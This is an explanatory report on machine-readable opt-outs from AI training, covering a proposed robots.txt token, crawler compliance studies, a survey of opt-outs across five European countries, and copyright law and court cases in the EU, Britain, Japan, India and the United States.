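Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a simpler format. Kelley is a technical lead for standards at Anthropic and submitted the draft to the IETF on 30 October 2026. Sasson reproduces its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. As with Google-Extended, no crawler has this name, but any company can choose to read the group. The format uses only the ordinary grammar of robots.txt, so many existing crawlers could read it with little change, which Cooper considers its main value. Site owners need to add the group even if they already block all crawlers with an asterisk group, because an asterisk never matches the token and so doesn't state a training preference.

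The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and Cooper says that people submit over 1,000 a year. What makes this one matter is who promised to follow it:

| Company | Commitment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support the token | Work under way |
| OpenAI | Honour it for training, and keep its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |
| Google | Treat it as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site sets that separately | 2027 |
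| Microsoft | Honour it, and add separate preferences for single pages and for grounding | From 1 February 2027 |
| Meta | None | None |

Reports differ on whether Anthropic has adopted the token. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in *The Verge* that it already had. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) says an Anthropic engineer told an IETF mailing list that the company had started building support. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and promises details later. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, but he did not commit to the token.

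Google's *Changelog* records only an intention to support the signal. According to the longer explanation quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training. The same two lines therefore block more uses at Google than at OpenAI. A newspaper may want Gemini to link to its articles but not train on them. If it posts only the token, Google will treat it as refusing both. If it also explicitly allows Google-Extended, it can appear in Gemini's answers, but it seems to have allowed training too.

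*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes controls that let a newspaper refuse training and still have Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. However, Microsoft will stop treating the older NoArchive and NoCache tags as refusals of AI use. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites relying on these tags will lose their opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. An owner who set a tag years ago and forgot it will probably not hear of the deadline.

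*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards. Springer called it "the antithesis" of the standards process for four companies to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. He also objects that, as he reads the draft, training is allowed unless a publisher refuses. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty make the same objection, and a better token wouldn't answer it because every opt-out works this way.

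Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the token "window dressing", though he sees some value in it as one more control among many. The four companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. Cooper objects that Google and Microsoft, which run nearly the whole web search market, could have given sites an equally simple way to accept search while refusing training, but did not. She thinks the token may become the usual way to refuse training whatever the IETF decides, because of the companies behind it.

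### One refusal, from file to corpus

Suppose the local newspaper adds the token to its robots.txt once all four companies have implemented it. Crawlers may store a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so some will still use the old version for the first day. After that they continue to fetch the articles because, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains, the token governs how companies use content rather than whether bots can fetch it. Each company then has to keep a record of the refusal with every article through cleaning and filtering, until it decides what goes into the corpus, but the newspaper can't see whether this happens.

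Like any refusal, a website's signal may not cover copies that the companies already hold. Under the rule Illyes and Thomson give for Content-Usage, a change applies only after the crawler has read the new file and then fetched the page again. The Apertus team applied refusals to older crawls, but OpenAI doesn't promise to do so.

To stay out of the Common Crawl archive, the newspaper has to block the archive's crawler, CCBot, by name. Otherwise, a developer can download the newspaper's articles from the archive without visiting its site. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that block AI crawlers by name, the share that also block CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

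Commercial scrapers also collect pages and sell the text. Their crawlers may use names the newspaper doesn't know, or identify themselves as ordinary browsers. The buyer may not know what the site's robots.txt looked like when the scraper copied the page. A contract could require the seller to pass that information on, though the four companies don't mention such a contract in their promises.

The newspaper's refusal doesn't cover reposts on other sites either, and for widely shared articles these are probably the main way the text still gets into training data. Illyes and Thomson mention that a publisher could embed the preference in the text file itself or register the work in a database that developers consult. But plain text has no standard place for such a note, and their draft leaves both methods for others to work out.

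Finally, the token has no effect on a company that hasn't agreed to read it. The newspaper still needs a separate group for Meta's crawler, and another for each new company's crawler. Owen advises site owners to keep their existing rules.

### What crawlers do with the file

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the files on their own institution's websites and following the server logs for 40 days. They tracked 130 bots that identified themselves, along with many anonymous ones. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. The experiment covers only one institution's sites, and bots that give false names are hard to track. Still, the results suggest that bots are least likely to obey a complete refusal, since that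 is the strictest rule.

AI search crawlers mostly fetch pages for retrieval, so their behaviour is weak evidence about training. The same applies to *Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?* (2026), in which Lopez-Fonseca and colleagues trace the pages that assistants access, including those not shown in the answer. A company could respect refusals when it collects training data but ignore them when a user asks about a particular page, perhaps on the grounds that a person requested the page.

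Abu-Fadel reports figures from ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers on more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests there in 30 days, and only 0.15% of those were for robots.txt. That share looks much worse than it is, because it doesn't show that the crawlers ignored the file the other 99.85% of the time.

Crawlers don't need to fetch robots.txt before every page, however. A crawler that reads the file once a day and then fetches 10,000 permitted pages complies perfectly, though the file accounts for only 0.01% of its requests, while for a crawler that reads the file before every page and ignores it, the share is 50%. The four companies' crawlers seem to read the file often, since 0.15% of a billion requests is 1.5 million, or about 1,000 a day for each of 50 properties. To find out whether they obey it, one would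 have to count the pages they fetched that the file disallowed.

Even that count wouldn't show whether a company honours the new token, because a company that honours it may fetch exactly the same pages as one that ignores it. The difference is only in the training corpus, which outsiders mostly can't check.

Site owners who don't want to rely on voluntary compliance can block crawlers at the network level, so that the server refuses to send the page. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to do this. Blocking stops crawlers that identify themselves, even if they ignore robots.txt, and it also lets a site charge for access. A scraper that looks like an ordinary reader can still get through.

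### Who writes the refusals

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, was the first large audit of refusals. It examined the websites behind three AI training corpora and found that restrictions had risen sharply within a single year. According to Lawenda, it found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Lawenda also cites a Reuters Institute count showing that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries already blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

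Such sites have lawyers and web teams, so someone there probably decided to refuse. Lawenda, at the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, asked whether the same is true of ordinary websites. In October 2026 he crawled the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded that summer, and 3,445,751 of them responded. He counted a site as opting out if it barred at least one known AI crawler from the whole site, used one of the machine-readable signals, or refused in plain words in robots.txt or a similar file. He did not count asterisk groups that block every crawler, because they don't mention AI.

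To work out who had written each file, he then compared it with the templates that web platforms and hosting companies use and with the files on other sites. As a check, a language model labelled 300 sites without seeing his results. In 299 cases, its labels matched his results on whether there was a refusal.

Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults, which apply unless the owner changes them, accounted for 15% to 20% of the opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, but 71% in Slovakia and 78% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for cases where a platform sets the signal for the sites it hosts.

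The effect of the default is plain when one compares platforms:

| Platform | What the owner must do to refuse | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, online shops in Poland | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, online shops | Nothing | 60.3% in the Czech Republic, 62.4% in Slovakia, 67.0% in Hungary |
| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
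| Squarespace, a website builder | Select a setting | 0.19% |

Shoptet's default is the Content-Signal line shown earlier, which allows search and refuses training. Lawenda checked 25 of its shops in Common Crawl's archive. The line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software update. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%. In about a month, Shoptet seems to have more than quadrupled the number of Czech websites on the list that refuse AI training.

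The platforms that sites use also explain most of the differences between the five countries, even though these countries have written the EU's rule into national law in different words. Once Lawenda took account of which platform each site used, the Czech Republic's lead over Germany shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and Slovakia's from 2.36 to 0.38. He identified platforms from the same file that carries the refusal, so the calculation doesn't prove that platforms cause the differences, but given the timing of the Shoptet update, it is hard to think of another explanation.

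Few site owners seem to write their own refusal. Lawenda found that 43% of the files that matched no template and no other site still looked machine-generated. When he ignored trivial differences such as blank lines and the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had a unique file with a refusal.

### What Common Crawl's lists miss

Any survey that draws its sites from Common Crawl misses most sites that block CCBot, because they rarely get into the archive. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete, public Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. The gap came from sites that block CCBot, which made up 2.75% of the sites not on the list and 0.35% of those on it.

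Defaults set only 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71% on the Slovak list, while unique files accounted for 47% rather than 22%. The list overstates the share of defaults because Shoptet's line doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, while many owners who wrote their own files do block it and are missing. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but nobody can check because the Czech registry doesn't publish its domains.

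The 2.09% figure for Cloudflare customers who switch on its ready-made file is probably too low, possibly by a wide margin. The file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites in the Slovak sample that used it were not on the Common Crawl list. The true share would still have to be far higher to come near IdoSell's 95.2%, so the basic finding about defaults holds.

An opt-out rate of a few per cent also understates how much text the opt-outs cover. Sites on a list of the most popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, and 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the worldwide top 10,000 opted out. Popular sites tend to have more text, and often better text, than a small shop's site. Lawenda's survey is therefore a good guide to how website owners behave, but not to what a developer would lose by respecting their opt-outs.

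### Whether a default counts as consent

Lawenda judges a signal by whether it reflects the rights holder's informed choice, and Shoptet's default doesn't meet that standard. The line appeared on existing shops, and he did not survey their owners on whether they had noticed it. About 1% of the shops carry a line that allows every use, so at least a few owners seem to have found the setting and changed it.

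A platform that refuses AI training by default may be doing what its customers want. Hardly anyone switches on an optional refusal, but people who leave it off may still care. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2025) and found that demand for tools like robots.txt was strong, but that the artists knew little about them and had little control over the sites that host their work. For these artists, a default refusal is closer to what they want than an empty robots.txt file. However, artists have more reason than most to object to AI training, and other customers, such as shops, may not mind it.

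A shop may even lose by refusing AI robots, since its owner might well want AI assistants to recommend it. IdoSell's default keeps these robots out unless the merchant admits them. Shoptet's default is narrower because it sets no signal for AI answers. Platform defaults also affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text developers can use, which gives a few software companies considerable influence over the data available in these small languages.

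A missing robots.txt file isn't consent either. The Apertus team treated sites without one as willing, though their owners had made no decision. If someone has to guess, a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong permission. A site owner can change the setting and be included in the next corpus, but the influence of a site's text is hard to remove from a model already trained on it. Developers therefore have good reason to honour default refusals, even if these don't fully count as the owner's decision. Whether the law requires them to is still unsettled.

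Platforms could avoid much of the problem by asking customers whether to refuse AI training. Cloudflare's question to new customers records an actual decision with one click, although the wording and any preselected answer could still steer people. Shoptet could ask its existing shops a similar question and keep the refusal in place until they reply.

Whoever runs the site would still decide whether to allow AI training, and they may not have written the text. Online shops often use manufacturers' product descriptions, and the posts on a forum belong to its members. If the forum's owner allows training, a member who objects can't use robots.txt to refuse.

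## When the law makes a refusal binding

In the European Union, a company that ignores a newspaper's refusal may be infringing copyright, even if it never promised to read the file that states it. The 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market gives the refusal legal force, and the AI Act of 2024 requires model developers to look for it.

### The European rule, step by step

EU law gives authors and publishers the exclusive right to authorise copying, even when the copy is temporary or partial. A developer that crawls an article therefore needs either permission or an exception.

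Article 4 of the directive provides an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Companies can use the exception for profit, but they must have lawful access to the work, which rules out pirate sites and bypassed paywalls.

Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rightholders withdraw their works from the exception for text and data mining by expressly reserving that use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Once a newspaper has reserved its articles, a developer needs a licence to copy them for mining.

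Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by universities, non-profit institutes and similar bodies. Rightholders can't opt out of that one.

The AI Act adds a duty towards the public authorities. Under Article 53(1)(c), anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting Article 4(3) reservations. The European Commission enforces this and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The newspaper gets none of that money. To stop a developer or claim damages, it has to sue for copyright infringement and prove that the developer copied its articles.

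In the EU, complying with the shared robots.txt token is probably less voluntary than the companies behind it suggest. If the token counts as a machine-readable reservation, it also binds Meta, which has not promised to honour it.

Many sites name only GPTBot in their refusals, which may reserve rights against OpenAI and nobody else. The directive refers to a reservation by rightholders, so a default that Shoptet sets for its shops may not qualify, especially where a manufacturer wrote the product descriptions. But a developer can't tell from the file who owns the text, so ignoring the refusal would be risky.

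If the newspaper refused in 2024, that doesn't make a copy from 2019 unlawful. But developers copy stored text again when they clean it and train on it, and the directive doesn't specify whether a refusal made in the meantime covers those later copies. The Apertus team avoided the problem by applying later refusals to its older crawls.

### The Code of Practice and the missing list of signals

The AI Act doesn't specify which signals a developer must read. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in such details. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to keep a copyright policy, respect paywalls and other technical barriers, avoid known piracy sites, and give rightholders a contact for complaints. Their crawlers must follow robots.txt and any other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically sound and widely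 used by rightholders.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies.

Deciding when a newer protocol has become widespread enough to count is harder than checking whether a site has a robots.txt file. In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which protocols should go on a list of generally accepted ones, to be reviewed at least every two years. Almost a year later, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, still said uniform standards were on their way, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026).

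The missing list currently makes little difference to most websites. Lawenda found that robots.txt rules and Content Signals were the main mechanism for more than 93% of opt-outs in each of the five countries he studied. The uncertainty matters more for photographers, authors and others whose work appears on sites they don't run, because they need an opt-out signal attached to the work.

### Kneschke v LAION

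The main European case on what counts as a valid refusal concerns one photograph by Robert Kneschke, a German photographer who sells pictures through a stock agency. LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that developers use to train image generators.

CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's own announcement, describes how LAION built its dataset. LAION took web addresses and image descriptions from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images. It used software to check how well each description matched its image and discarded the pairs that didn't match well enough. For the rest, it published the address and description but not the image. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded the preview of Kneschke's photograph from the agency's site, which prohibited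 access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

Kneschke sued for an injunction, but the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because it considered LAION's work scientific research. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) quotes a Munich lawyer, Kalhor-Witzel, who said that the court seemed willing to accept the agency's clause as an opt-out from the general exception. Even a valid refusal might therefore not help photographers when a court considers the use scientific research.

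The Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled against Kneschke, in December 2025, but it took a different view of the clause. It held that both exceptions covered LAION. The agency had written its prohibition in ordinary language, and Kneschke hadn't shown that machines could read such a sentence in late 2021. According to CEPIC, the court objected to the form of the refusal, not to the agency writing it for him.

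On this reasoning, the same sentence could have been invalid in 2021 and be valid today. KIberblick reports that Szpunar takes a similar view and would accept a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Language models can read such terms now, although running one over the terms of every site costs much more than checking a robots.txt file. Even then, a crawler may have to guess which bots the clause covers, because the agency surely didn't want to keep out search engines, which also use automated programs.

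The answer affects few websites. Lawenda examined terms pages in separate samples of 8,000 sites per country and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites refuse mining or AI training in their terms. In Germany, where two thirds of sites link to a terms page, counting refusals that appear only in the terms would add about 5% to the number of opt-outs. But he searched for clauses about mining and AI, so he may have missed general bans on bots like the agency's. These figures also count sites rather than works, and a single stock agency can hold millions of pictures.

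The research exception probably matters more than the wording. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes the exception as broad and unrestricted. The appeal court accepted that commercial developers could also use the dataset, which it saw as inherent in open-source work. A non-profit can therefore lawfully prepare material from people who have refused, and a company can build on the resulting dataset.

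But a company that uses LAION's list still has to download the pictures, and it makes those copies under the general exception, so Article 4(3) applies. A text corpus is different because it contains the articles themselves. The research exception allows a non-profit to make copies for its own research, but doesn't clearly allow the non-profit to give them to a company. If the courts allowed that, the opt-out would lose much of its value.

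Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026 (reported by AFP in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*). The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not any later training of a model on it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, since mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it yields information about whether the picture and caption match. Kneschke's argument seems weak, because the directive's definition sets no minimum size and LAION made the comparison billions of times.

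The court has not yet decided, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for its ruling. The ruling may not end the case, because the German provisions implement an EU directive and the court has to refer open questions about it to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. After the hearing, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the German judges as poised to refer questions about machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception.

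### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice already has one case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot in a Budapest court, which referred four questions to the Court. Two are about training and two are about Gemini's answers.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the one detailed example given by the publisher, Like Company. In July 2023 its site about Lake Balaton reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. When a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics who worried about the environment, neither of which appeared in the article. Like Company relies on a right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. This right is narrower than copyright, which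 the company doesn't claim in its articles.

Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Such opinions propose a solution before the judges decide, and the Court often follows them but doesn't have to. By early December the Court had not given judgment or announced a date for it.

The Advocate General advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about AI training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he did so because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training isn't an "online use" of a press publication. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had already urged caution because the facts were unclear.

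Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless discusses training at length, though he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. He considers that training involves reproducing protected works, and that the text and data mining exception generally permits this. He accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid reservations of rights.

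Szpunar also checked the exception against the three-step test, a general condition of EU copyright law. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. As Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. However, Szpunar also thinks individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs, and he concludes that the exception passes the test. The opt-out probably makes this conclusion easier to defend, since a publisher that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights.

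A Munich court had ruled less favourably for developers in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could recite song lyrics. According to the judgment summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the exception covers copies made while assembling the training data but not during training itself. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court saw memorised lyrics as a reproduction that remains in the model and serves no further mining purpose. OpenAI has appealed.

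If the Munich court is right about training, a newspaper wouldn't need to refuse, because developers would need a licence anyway. Szpunar's view fits the legislation better. Article 53(1)(c) requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under Article 4(3), which would be strange if training fell outside Article 4. The Munich court's argument about memorised lyrics is stronger, because a model that reproduces a song's lyrics has kept more than patterns and correlations.

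Szpunar considers Gemini's answers the relevant part of the case. When the chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, it can infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall or a block on scraping. It can also infringe if the answer reuses the article's way of telling the story so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such use were part of its business model or if it had failed to take suitable precautions. The dolphin summary probably does not infringe under this test, partly because so much of it was invented.

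Google argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly agree to their use by chatbots. Szpunar rejected this, in part because blocking Google's bots may also affect how a site appears in search. Yet he concludes that publishers have strong bargaining power, since chatbots need their news. Schrepel objects that these two points are inconsistent, because a publisher that blocks the bots risks losing the search traffic that brings in most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source, and finds no reference to the competition authorities that have studied it. His objection is stronger for retrieval than for training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse Gemini training and stay in Search.

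The two cases also show that the law is currently easier to enforce against developers who are open about their data, because rightholders need proof that their work was used. Kneschke could find his photograph because LAION publishes its dataset. Like Company couldn't show that Google had trained on its articles, because Google doesn't publish its corpus. Szpunar points to the training summaries that the AI Act requires as a way for rightholders to check whether developers respect their refusals. But the official template covers only the largest tenth of the domains a developer scraped, or less for small companies, so a small site about Lake Balaton could easily be missing even from a summary filled in fully and honestly. Dozens of models also seem to have no summary.

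### Who decides in other countries

Other governments have made different choices about what a developer may do when nobody has given permission. The table shows how they treat an ordinary newspaper article that is still in copyright:

| Place | May a company train on it without asking? | What a refusal changes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, until the rightholder refuses | The company needs a licence | By agreement |
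| United Kingdom | No | Nothing, since the company needs a licence anyway | By agreement |
| Australia | No | Nothing, since the company needs a licence anyway | By agreement |
| Japan | Usually yes | Usually nothing | None |
| India, as proposed | Yes, if it has lawful access | Nothing | A royalty set by the state |

The United States has no specific rule, and its courts decide case by case whether training is fair use.

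British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government consulted on its preferred option, an exception much like the EU's that would allow commercial training unless rights holders opted out. More than 11,000 people and organisations replied. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's preference. People who make a living from copyright had the most reason to reply, so the responses don't measure public opinion, but they made the plan hard to defend. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. The existing law therefore stays in place, and a British newspaper doesn't have to post an opt-out to keep its rights.

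Australia reached a similar position more directly. Its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of an exception in August 2025. Artists, publishers and broadcasters objected, and in October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. The government then asked an expert group to consider a paid collective licence, under which one organisation could license many works at once. Depending on its design, the licence could let individual authors stay out or could bind them all.

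Japan gives rightholders the least say. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that doesn't involve enjoying what the work expresses. This includes commercial training, even if the author objects. The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for example where a company copies a database that its owner sells for analysis. In guidance from 2024, the Agency for Cultural Affairs also treated training a model to reproduce a particular work's expression as outside the exception. It suggested that a robots.txt block can be evidence that a publisher plans to sell such a database. These limits can therefore protect a newspaper with a data business, but they give almost no protection to a blogger who simply dislikes AI.

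Under India's proposal, authors would be paid when developers train on their work but couldn't refuse permission. In December 2025 a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended that developers receive an automatic licence to train on any work they can lawfully access. In return, they would pay a share of their revenue once they earn money from the model. A central non-profit body would collect the royalties and distribute them through organisations that represent rightholders. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

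The committee defends this design by arguing that small authors can't negotiate with AI companies and start-ups can't negotiate with millions of authors. Opt-outs also mainly protect people who know about them. An Indian poet who has never heard of robots.txt would have some claim to payment under the committee's design, but under the European rule developers could use the poet's text for free because the poet hadn't opted out.

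But the proposal would pay authors without giving them any control, so for a writer whose objection is moral rather than financial, it is worse than the EU's scheme. The committee also needs a way to divide the money. If the central body can't see what a model trained on, it has to use a proxy, such as the number of works a publisher has registered, and that would reward large catalogues.

The British and Australian rules come closest to prior consent, though the consent is the copyright owner's and not the community's.

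### What copyright cannot reach

A strict national rule does little if companies train elsewhere. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place applies, even if the company later sells the model in Europe. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the image-generator company Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

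The EU tried to close the gap through the AI Act. Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, states that developers must have a copyright policy wherever they train. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, this is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU market by training where the rules are looser. But *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that a recital doesn't have the same force as an article, and Article 53 doesn't mention training abroad. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, sees a conflict between an act that covers every model offered in the EU and a copyright law that covers only copying within it. The Commission could perhaps fine a developer for having no policy on rights reservations, but a publisher would still struggle to sue over copies made in Virginia.

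Some lawyers want copyright itself to cover training done abroad. A French report, summarised in EAPIL's *French Report on the Applicable Law to Generative AI Models* (2026), proposes treating training and output as a single process, so that the law of the country where people use the model could apply to both. A Munich court went a long way towards this on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American music generator. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls it the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can create liability under German copyright law. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth for training in the United States, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. If higher courts agree, moving training abroad will no longer protect a company that wants German customers. But this is one regional court's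 order about six songs, and enforcing it abroad may be difficult.

Copyright does not protect facts or ideas, wherever the training happens, so anyone may repeat that Kozsó wanted dolphins. Szpunar makes the same point about the press publishers' right, which protects the investment in a publication but gives no monopoly on the news. A newspaper's reporting, arguments and opinions can therefore still reach a model through a blogger's paraphrase. This makes copyright a poor tool for a publisher that mainly wants to keep its views or discoveries out of a model.

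Copyright in the EU also expires, generally 70 years after the author's death. If a library scans newspapers from the 1890s and blocks AI crawlers in its robots.txt, the block doesn't work as a copyright reservation, because Article 4(3) gives the right of refusal to rightholders and the old articles no longer have any. The library can still refuse to serve the pages, or give bulk access only to those who sign a contract.

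Finally, the people in a text usually don't own it. If the newspaper reported on a woman's trial in 2015, copyright law lets the newspaper decide whether to reserve the article or license it for training, and gives her no say. European data protection law gives her some rights, including a right to object and, in some cases, to have data about her erased. But developers can argue that they have a legitimate interest in using personal data for training, which the European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 as a possible legal basis, subject to conditions. Data protection rights also belong only to living individuals, so they don't cover what the linguist wrote about elders who have since died, and they give the elders' tribe no claim as a group.

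## Publisher lawsuits and licences, and what they buy

The United States has no opt-out law like the EU's. An American newspaper that finds its articles in a training corpus can sue for copyright infringement, and the developer will almost certainly argue that training is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. If the courts accept that defence, developers will need licences only for what they can't lawfully get otherwise, such as articles behind a paywall or the right to show long extracts, whereas if the courts reject it, they will need permission for nearly everything. Publishers and AI companies have been signing licences before the courts settle the question.

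### Fair use and training

Judges weigh four factors when a defendant claims fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work (facts get less protection than fiction), how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. When judges consider purpose, they look especially at whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work and doesn't just replace it. AI developers copy whole works for profit, so their main argument is that training is transformative. Owners reply that training hurts their sales.

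In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors had sued over the use of books to train Anthropic's Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was buying printed copies, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. He held that it was not fair use to download more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a central library. The authors also argued that Claude would help produce a flood of competing books. Alsup rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint about schools teaching children to write well.

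In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took that worry much more seriously. He thought a model could harm authors through market dilution, for example by producing so many romance novels that human novelists sell fewer, even if it copies nobody's sentences. He therefore expected developers to need permission often. But the 13 authors had presented almost no evidence of dilution, so Meta won. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions rest on the evidence in their own cases and don't bind other judges.

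Market dilution is probably a weaker argument for newspapers than for novelists. A model trained on last year's articles can't describe this morning's council meeting unless it retrieves somebody's report of it, and the harm then comes from the retrieval rather than the training.

In September 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search engine on Westlaw's content. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), ROSS asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos, whose drafters turned thousands of headnotes into legal questions. The trial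 judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

The Third Circuit upheld that decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for much the same purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's view that training was only an intermediate step towards a rival product and "minimally transformative at best".

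The ruling has limits. ROSS's tool only returned passages from public court opinions and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York or California, where most of the big cases are. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026) says that ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

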